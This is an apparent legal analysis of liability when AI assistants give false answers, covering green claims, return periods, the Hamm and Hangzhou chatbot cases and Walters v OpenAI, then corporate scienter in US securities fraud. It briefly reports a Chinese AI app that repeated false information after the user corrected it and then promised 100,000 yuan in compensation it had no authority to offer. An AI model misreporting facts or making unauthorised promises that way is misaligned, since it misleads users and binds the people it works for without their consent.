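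The EU rule that most obviously applies is the ban on neutrality claims "based on the offsetting of greenhouse gas emissions". Read literally, the ban does not cover this claim, because the company's software made it up rather than basing it on offsets. Yet the ban would cover the same claim from a company that had bought and documented its offsets. A court might avoid this result by asking what a customer would assume the claim was based on, since hardly any electric heater could be neutral without offsets.

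Escaping that ban would do little to help the retailer. "Carbon neutral" without any explanation in the chat is probably a generic environmental claim, and the retailer cannot demonstrate the recognised excellent performance that such a claim requires. An energy rating would not be enough, because it measures efficiency, not emissions. If a court decided that the phrase was too specific to be generic, it could still apply the ordinary test for false information, which now expressly lists a product's environmental characteristics. The retailer would then have to produce evidence that the heater is carbon neutral, or the court would treat the claim as inaccurate.

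In Canada the question would be easier to settle, at least if a court read the answer as a promise of an environmental benefit. The retailer would have to prove that an adequate and proper test had been done, and nobody carried one out.

The assistant could also cause trouble by comparing products. If a customer asks which of the shop's heaters is best for the environment, it may pick one and give reasons. Under the new EU rules, a trader whose service compares products on environmental characteristics must tell consumers how it made the comparison, which products and suppliers it covered and how it keeps the information up to date. If the assistant improvises its comparisons, the trader has no fixed method to describe, and a customer who asked again might get a different recommendation.

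### What could count as proof for an improvised sentence?

Before publishing a slogan, an advertising department can collect evidence for it, have a lawyer check both and keep the record on file. An AI assistant generates its sentences as the customer reads them, so nobody can review them first. The American requirement to identify all the claims an advertisement conveys before making them is hard even to attempt when the retailer does not know what its assistant will tell customers.

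A model trained on product descriptions from the EU market is more likely to make unsupported green claims, because many of those descriptions contain them. The European Environmental Bureau cites official findings that three in four products on the EU market carry a green claim, and that over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. Segal cites Commission studies that found 40% of green claims have no substantiation at all.

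Testing would show how often it does so in a shop, but the legal literature offers little help. Singh and Singh (2025), in *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing*, list chatbot answers among the ways AI can misrepresent a company's environmental record, but they report no tests of assistants. They argue for strict corporate liability because, they say, existing law depends on human intent. That concern is fair for fraud and many other crimes, but consumer law and the substantiation rules mostly don't require intent. Their main example, Volkswagen's emissions software, doesn't fit the problem well because people at Volkswagen designed it to cheat.

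The retailer could keep test reports and certificates for each heater and let the assistant make environmental claims based only on those records. If the FTC later asked for the basis of an answer, the retailer could produce the record the assistant had retrieved, provided it had saved the version in use that day. However, the assistant's claim may still be broader than the genuine evidence behind it supports, which was also the problem with the ocean plastic. For example, a record may show that 80% of the cardboard in the box is recycled, and the assistant may describe the heater as "made with recycled materials".

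A list of permitted claims closes most of that gap. Employees write the sentences and check them against evidence, and the assistant may only choose among them and display them word for word, so each sentence again has a file of evidence behind it. The assistant can still attach a sentence to the wrong heater, but software can check product numbers far more reliably than paraphrases. Conversation is harder to control. If a customer reads an approved sentence about recycled cardboard and asks, "So it's carbon neutral?", answering "Yes" would make a claim that isn't on the list. The restriction therefore has to cover agreement as well as the assistant's own wording, and the assistant needs an approved reply for questions that the evidence doesn't answer.

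A high test score for the assistant would not substantiate its claim about a particular heater. Suppose the retailer put 10,000 environmental questions to the assistant before launch and found that 99% of the answers were correct. It could argue that this gave it a reasonable basis for believing any particular answer, because 99% is better odds than many scientific studies offer. But the Green Guides call for evidence "to substantiate that each of the marketing claims is true", and the assistant's average accuracy doesn't show what this heater emits. The wrong answers will also probably cluster around products with missing records, where the assistant answers without the relevant data.

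Test results would still support an advertisement about the assistant's own accuracy, and they could show that the retailer took care. But for claims about the heater's environmental qualities, the retailer needs a permitted sentence and a record that supports it.

### True claims that nobody may make

A rule that requires proof in advance also suppresses true claims. A small manufacturer may make an unusually clean heater but be unable to afford a study of its emissions from factory to scrapyard, while a large competitor can pay for one and advertise a worse heater. In June 2024, when Canada's law was about to take effect, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed nearly everything from its website, possibly including accurate claims, and blamed the new rules.

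How much truth is lost depends on the rule.

| Rule | True claim, no evidence | Claim with good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Green Guides | Deceptive if it matters to customers | Allowed |
| EU ban on generic claims | Banned | Allowed only with a recognised ecolabel or top rating |
| EU ban on offset-based neutrality | Banned | Banned, however good the offsets |
| Green Claims proposal (not law) | Would have been banned | Would mostly have needed independent checking first |
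| Canada, product claims | Unlawful | Allowed after an adequate and proper test |

The usual reply is "If you can prove it, you can say it," as Alfred Beerli, the head of the textile certification company OEKO-TEX, puts it in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026). Beerli's company sells that kind of proof. The slogan is not quite accurate, because a European company can no longer call a product neutral on the basis of documented offsets. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) adds that the EU now demands evidence without giving companies a clear way to prove their claims, because the law that was to set out the methods has stalled.

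A better reply is that customers cannot tell a true "eco-friendly" from a false one. If businesses can make either claim without evidence, customers learn nothing from the phrase and the small manufacturer gains little from using it. Requiring evidence makes the claim useful to both. Holding proof also costs less than the objection suggests, because a business can usually narrow its claim to fit the evidence it has. A manufacturer without a full emissions study can still say that half the steel in its heater is recycled if its purchase records show this. The objection is strongest against the EU's short list of acceptable proofs for generic claims, which can stop a company from calling an excellent product "green" because no ecolabel covers that kind of product. Even then, the company may still publish the facts that would have justified the word.

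The objection is even weaker for an assistant, because an assistant can say what information is missing. A retailer that can't call a heater carbon neutral in an advertisement leaves the subject out, and the customer never learns why. An assistant can answer, "We have no emissions data for this heater", and then give the customer the power rating and the share of recycled steel. This answer is true, the retailer can support all of it, and it is more useful to someone comparing heaters than an unsupported claim of "carbon neutral".

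## Where reasonable care still matters

A retailer can test its AI assistant thoroughly and still break consumer law with one wrong answer about returns, just as Team4 did with its brochure despite checking with the hotels. In some proceedings, the retailer's care is a defence. In others, a court can order the retailer to stop misleading customers without finding fault, but must find fault before it can award damages or impose a penalty. A customer who sues for negligence or deceit has to prove fault.

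### Defences for careful businesses

Canada's Competition Act has the clearest version of the due diligence defence, which protects a business that proves it took reasonable precautions. A court can order a business that misleads the public to stop, publish a correction, pay a penalty and refund buyers. If the business proves due diligence, the court can only order it to stop, according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada. That order lasts ten years unless the court shortens it. A Canadian court could therefore forbid a careful retailer from repeating the 60-day answer, but could not make it pay a penalty or refund buyers. Misleading the public knowingly or recklessly is a separate criminal offence.

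In the United Kingdom, giving consumers misleading information can be a criminal offence even if nobody intended to mislead them. A trader has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. It must also prove that the offence resulted from a mistake, an accident, information from someone else, another person's act or default, or some other cause beyond its control. This defence applies only to criminal prosecutions, so it does not protect the trader from the Competition and Markets Authority, which can impose civil fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

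The House of Lords applied an earlier version of this defence in *Tesco v Nattrass* in 1971. Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packets ran out, a shop worker put full-price ones on the shelf, and the store manager failed to notice. The Lords acquitted Tesco because it had a proper system for supervising its stores, and because the manager at fault counted as "another person". Tesco did not have to show that its system worked every time.

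A company that deploys an assistant could use the part of this reasoning about systems, but not the part about the manager, because an assistant is not a person. The company would have to attribute the false answer to a mistake, an accident or a cause beyond its control. The last is awkward, since courts treat an assistant's answers as the company's own partly because the company controls the assistant. The company would have to argue that it controlled the assistant in general but could not have controlled this answer.

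English courts have also looked closely at what businesses checked. In 1980 Boots failed to establish the defence over pencils with too much lead in their paint. It had required its suppliers to obey the law but had not tested samples. A few years later an importer of toxic wax crayons failed because it had tested only one packet from a batch of 10,800 dozen. A retailer that relies on its AI supplier's assurances, or tests the system with only three questions before launch, would be in a similar position.

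Australia's defences also apply only to prosecutions. A business can plead a reasonable mistake of fact, including one caused by reasonably relying on information from another person. It can instead show that the offence resulted from another person's act, an accident or a cause beyond its control, and that it took reasonable precautions. "Another person" does not include the business's own employees, so Tesco could not have blamed its manager in Australia. When the regulator seeks a civil penalty instead, the court may excuse an individual who acted honestly and reasonably, but not a company.

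### An order to stop costs less than damages

German unfair competition law requires fault for damages but not for an injunction. Since May 2022, consumers have been able to claim compensation from a business that intentionally or negligently misled them into a decision they would not otherwise have made. An association must show intent or gross negligence to make a business surrender the profits it made by misleading many customers.

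The Hamm case did not involve damages, but the court's alternative reasoning shows how a German judge might decide whether a deployer was negligent. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that Aesthetify would have lost even if it had only owed a duty to take reasonable precautions. The judges reasoned that people considering cosmetic procedures are especially interested in a doctor's qualifications because the media have reported on botched procedures for years. Aesthetify evidently knew of this interest, since its website advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed.

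The judges concluded that a careful business would have expected users to ask whether the two directors were specialists, and would have realized that the chatbot might invent an answer. They thought it was reasonable to expect the business to prevent the problem because it had been easy to fix later. They also noted that health care businesses have to meet especially strict standards.

Preventing misleading answers is harder than correcting them after a complaint, because a company has to identify the dangerous topics before launch, among everything users might ask. The judges answered that this topic was obvious. That is convincing for a clinic and its doctors' qualifications, and would be equally convincing for a shop and its return period. It would be much less convincing for an unusual question, such as whether a heater's cable is safe around a pet rabbit.

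Obtaining money is even harder under American federal law. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice regardless of what the company knew, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. If a company has broken one of the agency's specific rules, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of more than US$50,000 per violation, but it must show that the company had actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". The provision it used against Kohl's and Walmart, which relies on earlier decisions against other companies, requires actual knowledge.

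Refunds can also depend on fault. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not allow it to recover consumers' money. For deception that breaks no specific rule, the agency now has to win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". An isolated 60-day answer from a well-tested assistant is unlikely to meet that standard.

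British consumers have rights dating from 2014, which the government kept when the 2024 Act took effect. If the assistant's answer was a significant factor in the customer's decision to buy the heater, she can undo the purchase within 90 days, however careful the retailer was. That would give her longer to return the heater than the assistant promised. If she also wants damages for further losses, the retailer can rely on a due diligence defence much like the one in criminal cases.

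In Australia, a customer can recover damages for misleading conduct without proving that the business was at fault, as Chief Justice Gibbs explained in the furniture case. But a court may reduce her damages if she was careless, provided the business neither intended her loss nor caused it by fraud.

### Negligence and deceit in England

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on AI harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. Its statement does not bind courts, but English courts have cited its earlier ones. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement leaves out how AI systems form contracts,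 so it does not settle whether the customer can enforce the 60 days as a promise.

The taskforce found that existing law could deal with most cases. If a business puts a chatbot on its website, a court would probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English court has yet ruled on this. To decide whether the business was negligent, a court should examine the decisions made in designing, testing and deploying the chatbot, as well as the false output. This avoids the problem that software itself cannot be careless, because the court can assess whether the people who launched it were.

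Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as saying that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This passage is about causation, specifically whether the system's autonomous act breaks the link between someone's carelessness and the harm. It does not remove the need to prove carelessness, although read alone it sounds close to strict liability, because everyone can foresee that an assistant will sometimes be wrong. The taskforce concludes that without fault, a contract term or one of the narrow strict liability rules, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means with the customer.

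Deceit is harder to prove than negligence. The developer or deployer must have intended the false output or been reckless about whether it was true, and also intended someone to believe it. A retailer wants customers to believe its assistant, but one that tests and corrects the assistant is not indifferent to the truth.

Care helps less under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. Suppose a landlord buys 20 heaters after the assistant tells him he can return them within 60 days. If the false answer induced him to buy, he can claim damages unless the retailer proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the answer and did believe it. The retailer's staff believed the period was 14 days, so however well they had tested the assistant, they cannot easily say they believed "60 days". A court might accept a reasonable belief that the assistant was generally accurate, but that would stretch the wording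 of the Act. Consumers who have the 2014 rights cannot use this claim, so it mainly matters to business buyers.

### A chatbot that promised to pay for its mistakes

A Chinese user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions in 2025 and received false information about a campus. He tried to correct it, but the app still responded that the information was right. Its output then stated that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed the app and offered it to the public.

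The court dismissed the claim in a judgment it announced in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out the reasoning. The promise did not bind the company, because the app was not its agent or messenger and nothing showed that the company had used the app to offer compensation. The user also could not reasonably rely on the promise, because such systems are so unpredictable.

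The court judged the false information separately, by whether the company had taken reasonable care. It treated generative AI as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply. The law required the company to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but not to guarantee correct answers. The company had warned users on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required security assessments and showed that it had several layers of technical safeguards. The court found no fault, and the user had not proved any actual loss.

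This ruling should give the retailer little reassurance. One of the court's main reasons was that a general-purpose app receives huge numbers of unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider cannot check every answer, but a shop's assistant receives the same few questions about returns every day. The Hangzhou company's app was also describing someone else's campus, whereas the retailer sets its own return period. In *Moffatt*, which was also decided on negligence, Air Canada lost over a statement about its own fares.

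China's highest court has since made ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm from AI, unless a law provides otherwise. Under its guidance of 7 September 2026, which Zhao describes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, its risks, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. The last factor would again count more against a shop than against a general-purpose app.

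### The radio host and the industry standard

American defamation law generally requires proof of at least negligence when a statement concerns a matter of public interest. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In 2025, a Georgia court found that Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, had met neither standard.

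Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes produce falsehoods. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which would be strict liability. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes this part of the order. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI had fallen short, but he offered none. On actual malice, OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce false answers were "industry-leading", and Walters did not call anyone to dispute this.

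Walters also admitted that he had suffered no harm. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he could not obtain punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia law requires. A better-prepared claimant could make a much stronger case, for example by showing that the developer knew of a cheap way to prevent a particular kind of error and did not use it.

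Eric Goldman's blog points out another weakness. If courts measure care by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the standard it is judged by, while smaller companies may struggle to meet it. The Hangzhou court's test has a similar problem because it asked for ordinary industry measures and average market reliability. An American case from 1932 offers an answer. A federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying working radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although most tug owners did not provide them either. By the same reasoning, if displaying a returns policy word for word is cheap and effective, a court can expect a shop to do it even if other shops do not.

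### What a careful deployer does

The Hamm reasoning suggests that a shop should first test the questions that customers are most likely to ask and that would matter most to them if answered wrongly, such as those about returns, prices, delivery and safety. The tests should use customers' own phrasing, including leading questions like "I have 60 days, don't I?", and the shop should repeat them whenever it changes the model or the policy.

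The crayon case raises the question of how many tests are enough. If the assistant answers 3,000 varied questions about returns without an error, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate on such questions is below one in 1,000. At 500 such questions a day, an error rate near that limit could still produce a false answer about every other day. Ten test questions without an error would be compatible with an error rate of more than 20%.

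Restricting the assistant to reliable documents is necessary but may not be enough. Aesthetify's chatbot invented the directors' titles even though, according to the company, its contractor had trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs. Displaying approved text word for word is safer.

No test covers everything, so the retailer also has to monitor the assistant once customers are using it. Software can search each day's transcripts for return periods other than 14 days, which is far easier than checking every answer. A customer's complaint should reach someone who can stop the assistant from answering questions on that topic the same day. The retailer should then look for other customers who received the same answer, because correcting the software doesn't help someone who still believes she has 60 days.

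Finally, the retailer has to keep records. Walters lost partly because the claimant must prove negligence, but under a due diligence defence the business must prove that it took care. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, recommends that AI providers keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings. Test results, and the reasons for decisions made about them, would be at least as useful, because a retailer that tested carefully but kept no results may be unable to prove that it did.

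### Would all this protect the retailer?

Suppose the retailer took all of these precautions. The assistant passed 3,000 test questions, and the software displays the returns policy whenever it recognizes a question about returns. One evening a customer asks whether her sister will still have time to change her mind about the heater after New Year. The software does not recognize this as a question about returns, so the model answers that her sister has 60 days. The retailer finds the transcript the next morning and fixes the problem, but cannot warn the customer because she was not logged in. She buys the heater in one of the retailer's stores and tries to return it on day 30.

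| Remedy | Does the retailer's care prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Order to stop in Canada, Germany, Australia or the US | No |
| Canadian penalty, correction or refund order | Yes, if the retailer proves due diligence |
| UK prosecution | Probably, if the court accepts the answer as a mistake, an accident or beyond the retailer's control |
| UK civil fine | No, but it should reduce the amount |
| Undoing the purchase in the UK | No |
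| Further damages for a UK consumer | Probably, under a similar defence to the one in a prosecution |
| Australian prosecution | Probably, under the defence for accidents and causes beyond the retailer's control |
| Australian civil penalty | No, but it should reduce the amount |
| Australian damages | No |
| German damages | Yes, because the retailer was not negligent |
| FTC civil penalty | Almost certainly, because the retailer lacked the required knowledge |
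| Negligence or deceit | Yes |

The order to stop may do more harm than it seems to. The retailer's reasonable precautions have already failed once, so to be sure of obeying an order never to state a false return period, it may have to stop the model from discussing returns at all. A German court would fine the retailer for another false answer only if the retailer was at fault, but after an injunction it would be harder for the retailer to argue that it could not have expected the problem.

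Few retailers will have such favourable facts. Displaying the policy is so easy that a shop which let the model state return periods freely would struggle to prove it took all reasonable precautions, even if it had tested the model thoroughly. The Hamm judges would probably also ask why nobody had thought of Christmas presents, since any shop expects questions about them in December. Even a retailer with a good defence would spend far more proving it than taking back one heater.

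## When a company counts as knowing that its statement is false

In the heater example, the retailer's assistant also told a shareholder, wrongly, that all the company's products were certified. Suppose the chief executive had made this claim on a call with investors, when a fifth of the products had lost their environmental certificates. When the truth comes out, the share price falls, and people who bought shares after the call sue the company for fraud in an American court. Unlike most customers who sue under consumer law, they have to prove that the company had scienter, meaning that it intended to deceive, knew the statement was false or, in most courts, was severely reckless about whether it was true.

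A company has no mind of its own, and the employee who spoke may not be the one who knew the truth. American courts disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's.

### What investors have to prove

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities such as shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American securities markets, used its powers under that section to issue Rule 10b-5. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact, and statements that mislead because they leave out a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it significant. Ligansky, in *Speech Without Speakers*, lists what a private investor must prove:

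- The defendant made a materially false or misleading statement.
- The defendant had scienter.
- The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
- The investor relied on it.
- The investor lost money.
- The statement caused the loss.

Reliance is relatively easy to prove because, as Erickson explains in *Structural Scienter*, courts presume that investors in a widely traded share relied on a market price that reflected the company's public statements. A shareholder who never heard the chief executive's call can therefore still sue. No similar presumption helps shareholders prove scienter. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, requires more than "simple or even inexcusable negligence". Recklessness counts only if the defendant knew of the danger of misleading investors, or if that danger was too obvious to miss. The Supreme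 Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough, but every appeals court that has considered the question has held that it is.

Investors also have to present much of their case before they can see the company's files. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage baseless lawsuits, a complaint must describe specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court explained this test in a 2007 case against Tellabs. A judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, considers them together, and decides whether the guilty explanation is cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent one.

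Suppose the complaint against the retailer shows that the chief executive received an email about the lost certificates an hour before the call. He may have read it and lied, or he may not have opened it. If the first explanation is cogent and as convincing as the second, the case can go on. Without the email, the investors would probably lose. They can't demand the company's emails while the judge is considering whether to dismiss the case, so they have to rely on public documents, former employees and leaks.

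This early stage decides most of these cases. Erickson counts 6,550 securities class actions between 1996 and early 2024. Of these, 5,980 had ended in settlement or dismissal, and only nine had reached a trial verdict. A rule about whose state of mind counts as the company's therefore mostly determines which complaints are strong enough to produce a settlement.

### One employee speaks and another knows

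A company can be liable for securities fraud only if it has scienter, which is a mental state, but a company has no mind. A federal judge in New Jersey described this difficulty in 2024, in *In re Celgene Corporation, Inc. Securities Litigation*. Courts usually look for a person who had scienter and then decide whether to impute it to the company, which means treating that person's state of mind as the company's own.

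Celgene had announced that it would soon apply for approval of a drug. Its employees had meanwhile discovered that the drug might produce a by-product in the body. The regulator sent the application back because it contained too little information about the by-product, and Celgene's share price fell by about 8.5%. The judge ruled that a jury could find that two executives had scienter about some of the announcements, and that their scienter could be imputed to the company. He found that a third employee, who managed the site that did much of the development work, had no scienter, and said he would not have imputed it to Celgene anyway.

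The two steps work well if the person who made the statement knew it was false. In *Riding the Fence on Collective Scienter*, Crow (2010) imagines three cases in which a drug company's speaker didn't know. In the first, the chief executive praises a new drug without knowing that scientists in a small foreign laboratory have found a terrible side effect and told nobody. In the second, the finance chief knows about the side effect and asks employees to keep quiet while the chief executive praises the drug. In the third, the chief executive knows but says nothing in public, and lets a public relations department that doesn't know issue the false statements.

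In all three cases somebody at the company knew the truth, but there may be cases where nobody does. Suppose one of the retailer's buyers knows that a supplier has lost its certification, and a stock controller knows that this supplier makes a fifth of the retailer's range, but neither knows what the other knows. The chief executive, who knows neither fact, announces that everything is certified. The company's files and employees together hold all the information needed to see that he is wrong, but no one at the company knows enough to recognize the mistake.

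### Speakers, suppliers and silent managers

Under the narrowest rule, only the state of mind of the person who made the statement matters. In 2002 a federal trial court in California held that a company does not commit fraud merely because one officer says something that another knows to be false. The officer who spoke must have known it was false or been deliberately reckless.

The Fifth Circuit quoted that decision with approval in *Southland v. INSpire* (2004). Under the *Southland* test, a court considers the state of mind of the speaker, of officials who ordered or approved the statement, and of those who supplied information or language for it, but not everything that the company's employees happen to know. Lawyers often describe the test more narrowly, as looking only at the speaker's mind. The judges relied on a general common-law rule that, in fraud, the guilty state of mind must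 exist in someone who made the false statement or helped to cause it.

Investors who sue under this test must link the person who knew the truth to the false statement. Tupperware's shareholders failed to do this in the Eleventh Circuit, which follows *Southland*. They alleged a fraudulent sales scheme in Mexico, but the lower-level officials who knew about it were not "responsible for" what the chief executive and finance chief had told investors, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The Fifth Circuit itself relaxed the requirement slightly in 2016. In special circumstances, such as when the company is small or the subject is vital to its survival, it will now infer scienter from an officer's senior position without a direct link to the statement.

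In 2014 the Sixth Circuit adopted what it called a middle ground in a case against Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a Middle Ground Formulation* (2014) lists the people whose states of mind a court should consider: the speaker, anyone who authorized, prepared or reviewed the statement or supplied information for it, and any director or high-ranking manager who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the statement after it was made. This last group is the main addition to *Southland*. It would include Crow's finance chief, who had no part in the statement but let it stand.

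According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Sixth Circuit Articulates New Standard for Evaluating Corporate Scienter*, the Sixth Circuit wanted to protect companies from liability when a speaker innocently contradicts something an unconnected employee knew. One of the court's earlier decisions had seemed to make a company liable whenever any employee, even one in another country, knew that a claim about a product was wrong.

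Even when a manager on the Sixth Circuit's list knows of a problem, the company is not automatically liable, because it may not have intended to deceive investors about it. Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation* explains that the judges treated Omnicare as knowing what one high-ranking executive had learned from an audit of its reimbursement claims. They still dismissed the case because the investors had not shown a strong inference that Omnicare meant to defraud anyone.

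The same court made this distinction explicit two years later in a case against General Cable. An executive named Sandoval had known about theft and accounting errors in Brazil since January 2012 but did not report them to the company until September. The judges held that even if he had been reckless in sending his division's figures to the company, only his knowledge could be imputed to it, "not his state of mind". Simpson Thacher (2016) reads the decision as allowing courts to impute an executive's state of mind only if that executive made a public misstatement. That reading is hard to reconcile with the *Omnicare* list, which includes people who supply information for someone else's statement.

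### A culprit nobody can name

Under any of these tests, investors have trouble if they know that a statement was false but not who was behind it. This problem arose in *Tellabs* after the Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit. In the new decision, *Makor Issues & Right v. Tellabs Incorporated*, Posner (2008) used several hypothetical employees to analyze the problem.

In Posner's first example, a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings, and senior managers carelessly publish the figure without noticing the error. The company has no scienter, because nobody intended to deceive. Posner then imagines an embezzler who hides his theft, knowing that the company will mislead investors about its assets as a result. The company still has no scienter, because the embezzler is acting for himself. If an employee instead supplies a false figure to help the company, *Southland*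 implies that the company is liable, even if the managers who published the figure were innocent. Posner left this point open because the investors had not argued it.

In his best-known example, General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in 2006, when it had sold none. The investors could not name the liar, but somebody who approved such a dramatic announcement must have known enough about the company to realize that it was false. A court could therefore draw a strong inference that the company had scienter.

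The actual facts were less extreme but persuaded the judges in the same way. Tellabs had said that its new switching system, the 6500, was "available now" and that demand was very strong, yet it shipped none during the roughly six months the complaint covered. It also said that sales of its main product, the 5500, were still growing, although its largest customer had just halved its orders. Posner found it very hard to believe that none of the senior managers behind these statements knew the truth about the company's two most important products.

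The Second Circuit in New York took a similar position the same year in a case against Dynex Capital. According to McGuireWoods' *Second Circuit Affirms Securities Fraud Plaintiff's Ability to Plead Corporate Scienter* (2008), investors do not have to name a guilty individual in their complaint, but they must show a strong inference that someone whose intent counts as the company's had scienter. Dynex's investors had not shown this.

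The Second Circuit explained the limits of this approach in *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), which concerned two companies that made surgical gowns. The investor pointed to employees who allegedly knew about problems. Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees With Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements* reports that this was not enough because nothing connected those employees with the companies' public statements. The court said that a statement is dramatic enough to support an inference about what the company as a whole knew only in "exceedingly rare instances".

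Some lawyers describe these decisions as applying collective scienter, the theory that a company can have scienter even if no single identified person had it. The term covers two versions of the theory. In the SUV example, the court infers that a guilty person exists and only excuses the investors from naming that person. Under a stronger version, the company could be guilty even if everyone agreed that no such person existed. Erickson notes that the two versions may lead to the same result in practice, because most cases that survive the first stage settle before anyone has to identify the culprit.

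Ligansky would extend the inference beyond a company's main products. She imagines a drug company that calls a new cancer treatment completely safe, although a subsidiary's scientists know that it has a terrible side effect. Courts might reject the investors' case because the company does not yet earn anything from the drug. Ligansky argues that executives are just as likely to know the truth about a product on which the company's future depends. That is reasonable, but the scientists in her example work abroad for a subsidiary, so their warning may never have reached headquarters. A product's importance is weaker evidence of what executives knew when the information originated far from them.

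### The disagreement in 2026

The Supreme Court has not settled which of these rules is right, and several appeals courts, including the Third Circuit, have repeatedly declined to choose. The Ninth Circuit has suggested since 2008 that a dramatic falsehood might be enough to show a company's knowledge, even without identifying a particular person who knew. It has never decided a case on that basis, and in 2022 it questioned whether the theory was viable.

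A judge in Texas recently applied the narrow rule in a case against Exxon Mobil. Investors claimed that, in its annual report for 2015, the company had misrepresented the value and profitability of its Canadian oil sands and Rocky Mountain gas operations. The judge told the jurors that Exxon could have scienter only if a single official had it, and that they could not combine what different employees knew. On 14 May 2026 the jury found for Exxon and its officers on every claim.

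Goodwin's *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026) considers the instruction particularly important to the outcome, but the verdict form gives reason to doubt this. According to Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026), the jurors wrote that the investors had failed to prove any misrepresentation. If no statement was misleading, the jury did not need to decide whose state of mind counted as the company's. Exxon's lawyers at King & Spalding report that the judge later refused a new trial.

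Investors can lose even in courts that do not require them to name the guilty employee. The Fourth Circuit is one such court, and in February 2026 it ruled against a pension fund that was suing the car parts retailer Advance Auto Parts. The fund had not adequately alleged that executives had any reason to know the company's figures were wrong, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto Parts Investor Loses Bid to Reopen Accounting Suit* (2026).

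In August the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a case against the animal health company Elanco. Investors had accused Elanco of crediting its growth to strong demand while pushing excess stock onto distributors, an accusation similar to one Tellabs had faced. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2026) reports that the investors had not adequately alleged scienter.

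The Ninth Circuit was more receptive in February, when it partly revived a case against the toy maker Funko that a lower court had dismissed over falsity and scienter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the court to rehear the case, objecting to an "expansive view of scienter" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, 2026).

Lawyers who merely assert that a company knew the truth now take a financial risk. In December 2025, a federal court in Wisconsin ordered the Rosen Law Firm to pay the legal costs of Harbor Diversified, an airline holding company that the firm had accused of fraud without specific facts about scienter. Goodwin puts the final amount at about US$287,000.

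### Adding up what employees know

The strongest form of collective knowledge comes from criminal law. The Bank of New England had a legal duty to report cash withdrawals of more than US$10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than US$10,000. The bank did not report the withdrawals, and a jury convicted it. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both.

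The First Circuit upheld the conviction in 1987. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge among employees just as they divide work, so a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Freeman Law's *The Collective Knowledge Doctrine Generally* explains that courts developed the doctrine to stop companies from escaping criminal liability by compartmentalizing their employees' duties.

The decision is narrower than this summary suggests. The bank had to have acted wilfully as well as knowingly, and the judges did not add up innocent employees' intentions to create a guilty one. They accepted that a jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duty. The law also required the bank to act on the information it held, so a bank that never combines that information has failed to do what the law requires. A company that makes a mistaken announcement, by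 contrast, has not necessarily broken any duty to collect every relevant fact first.

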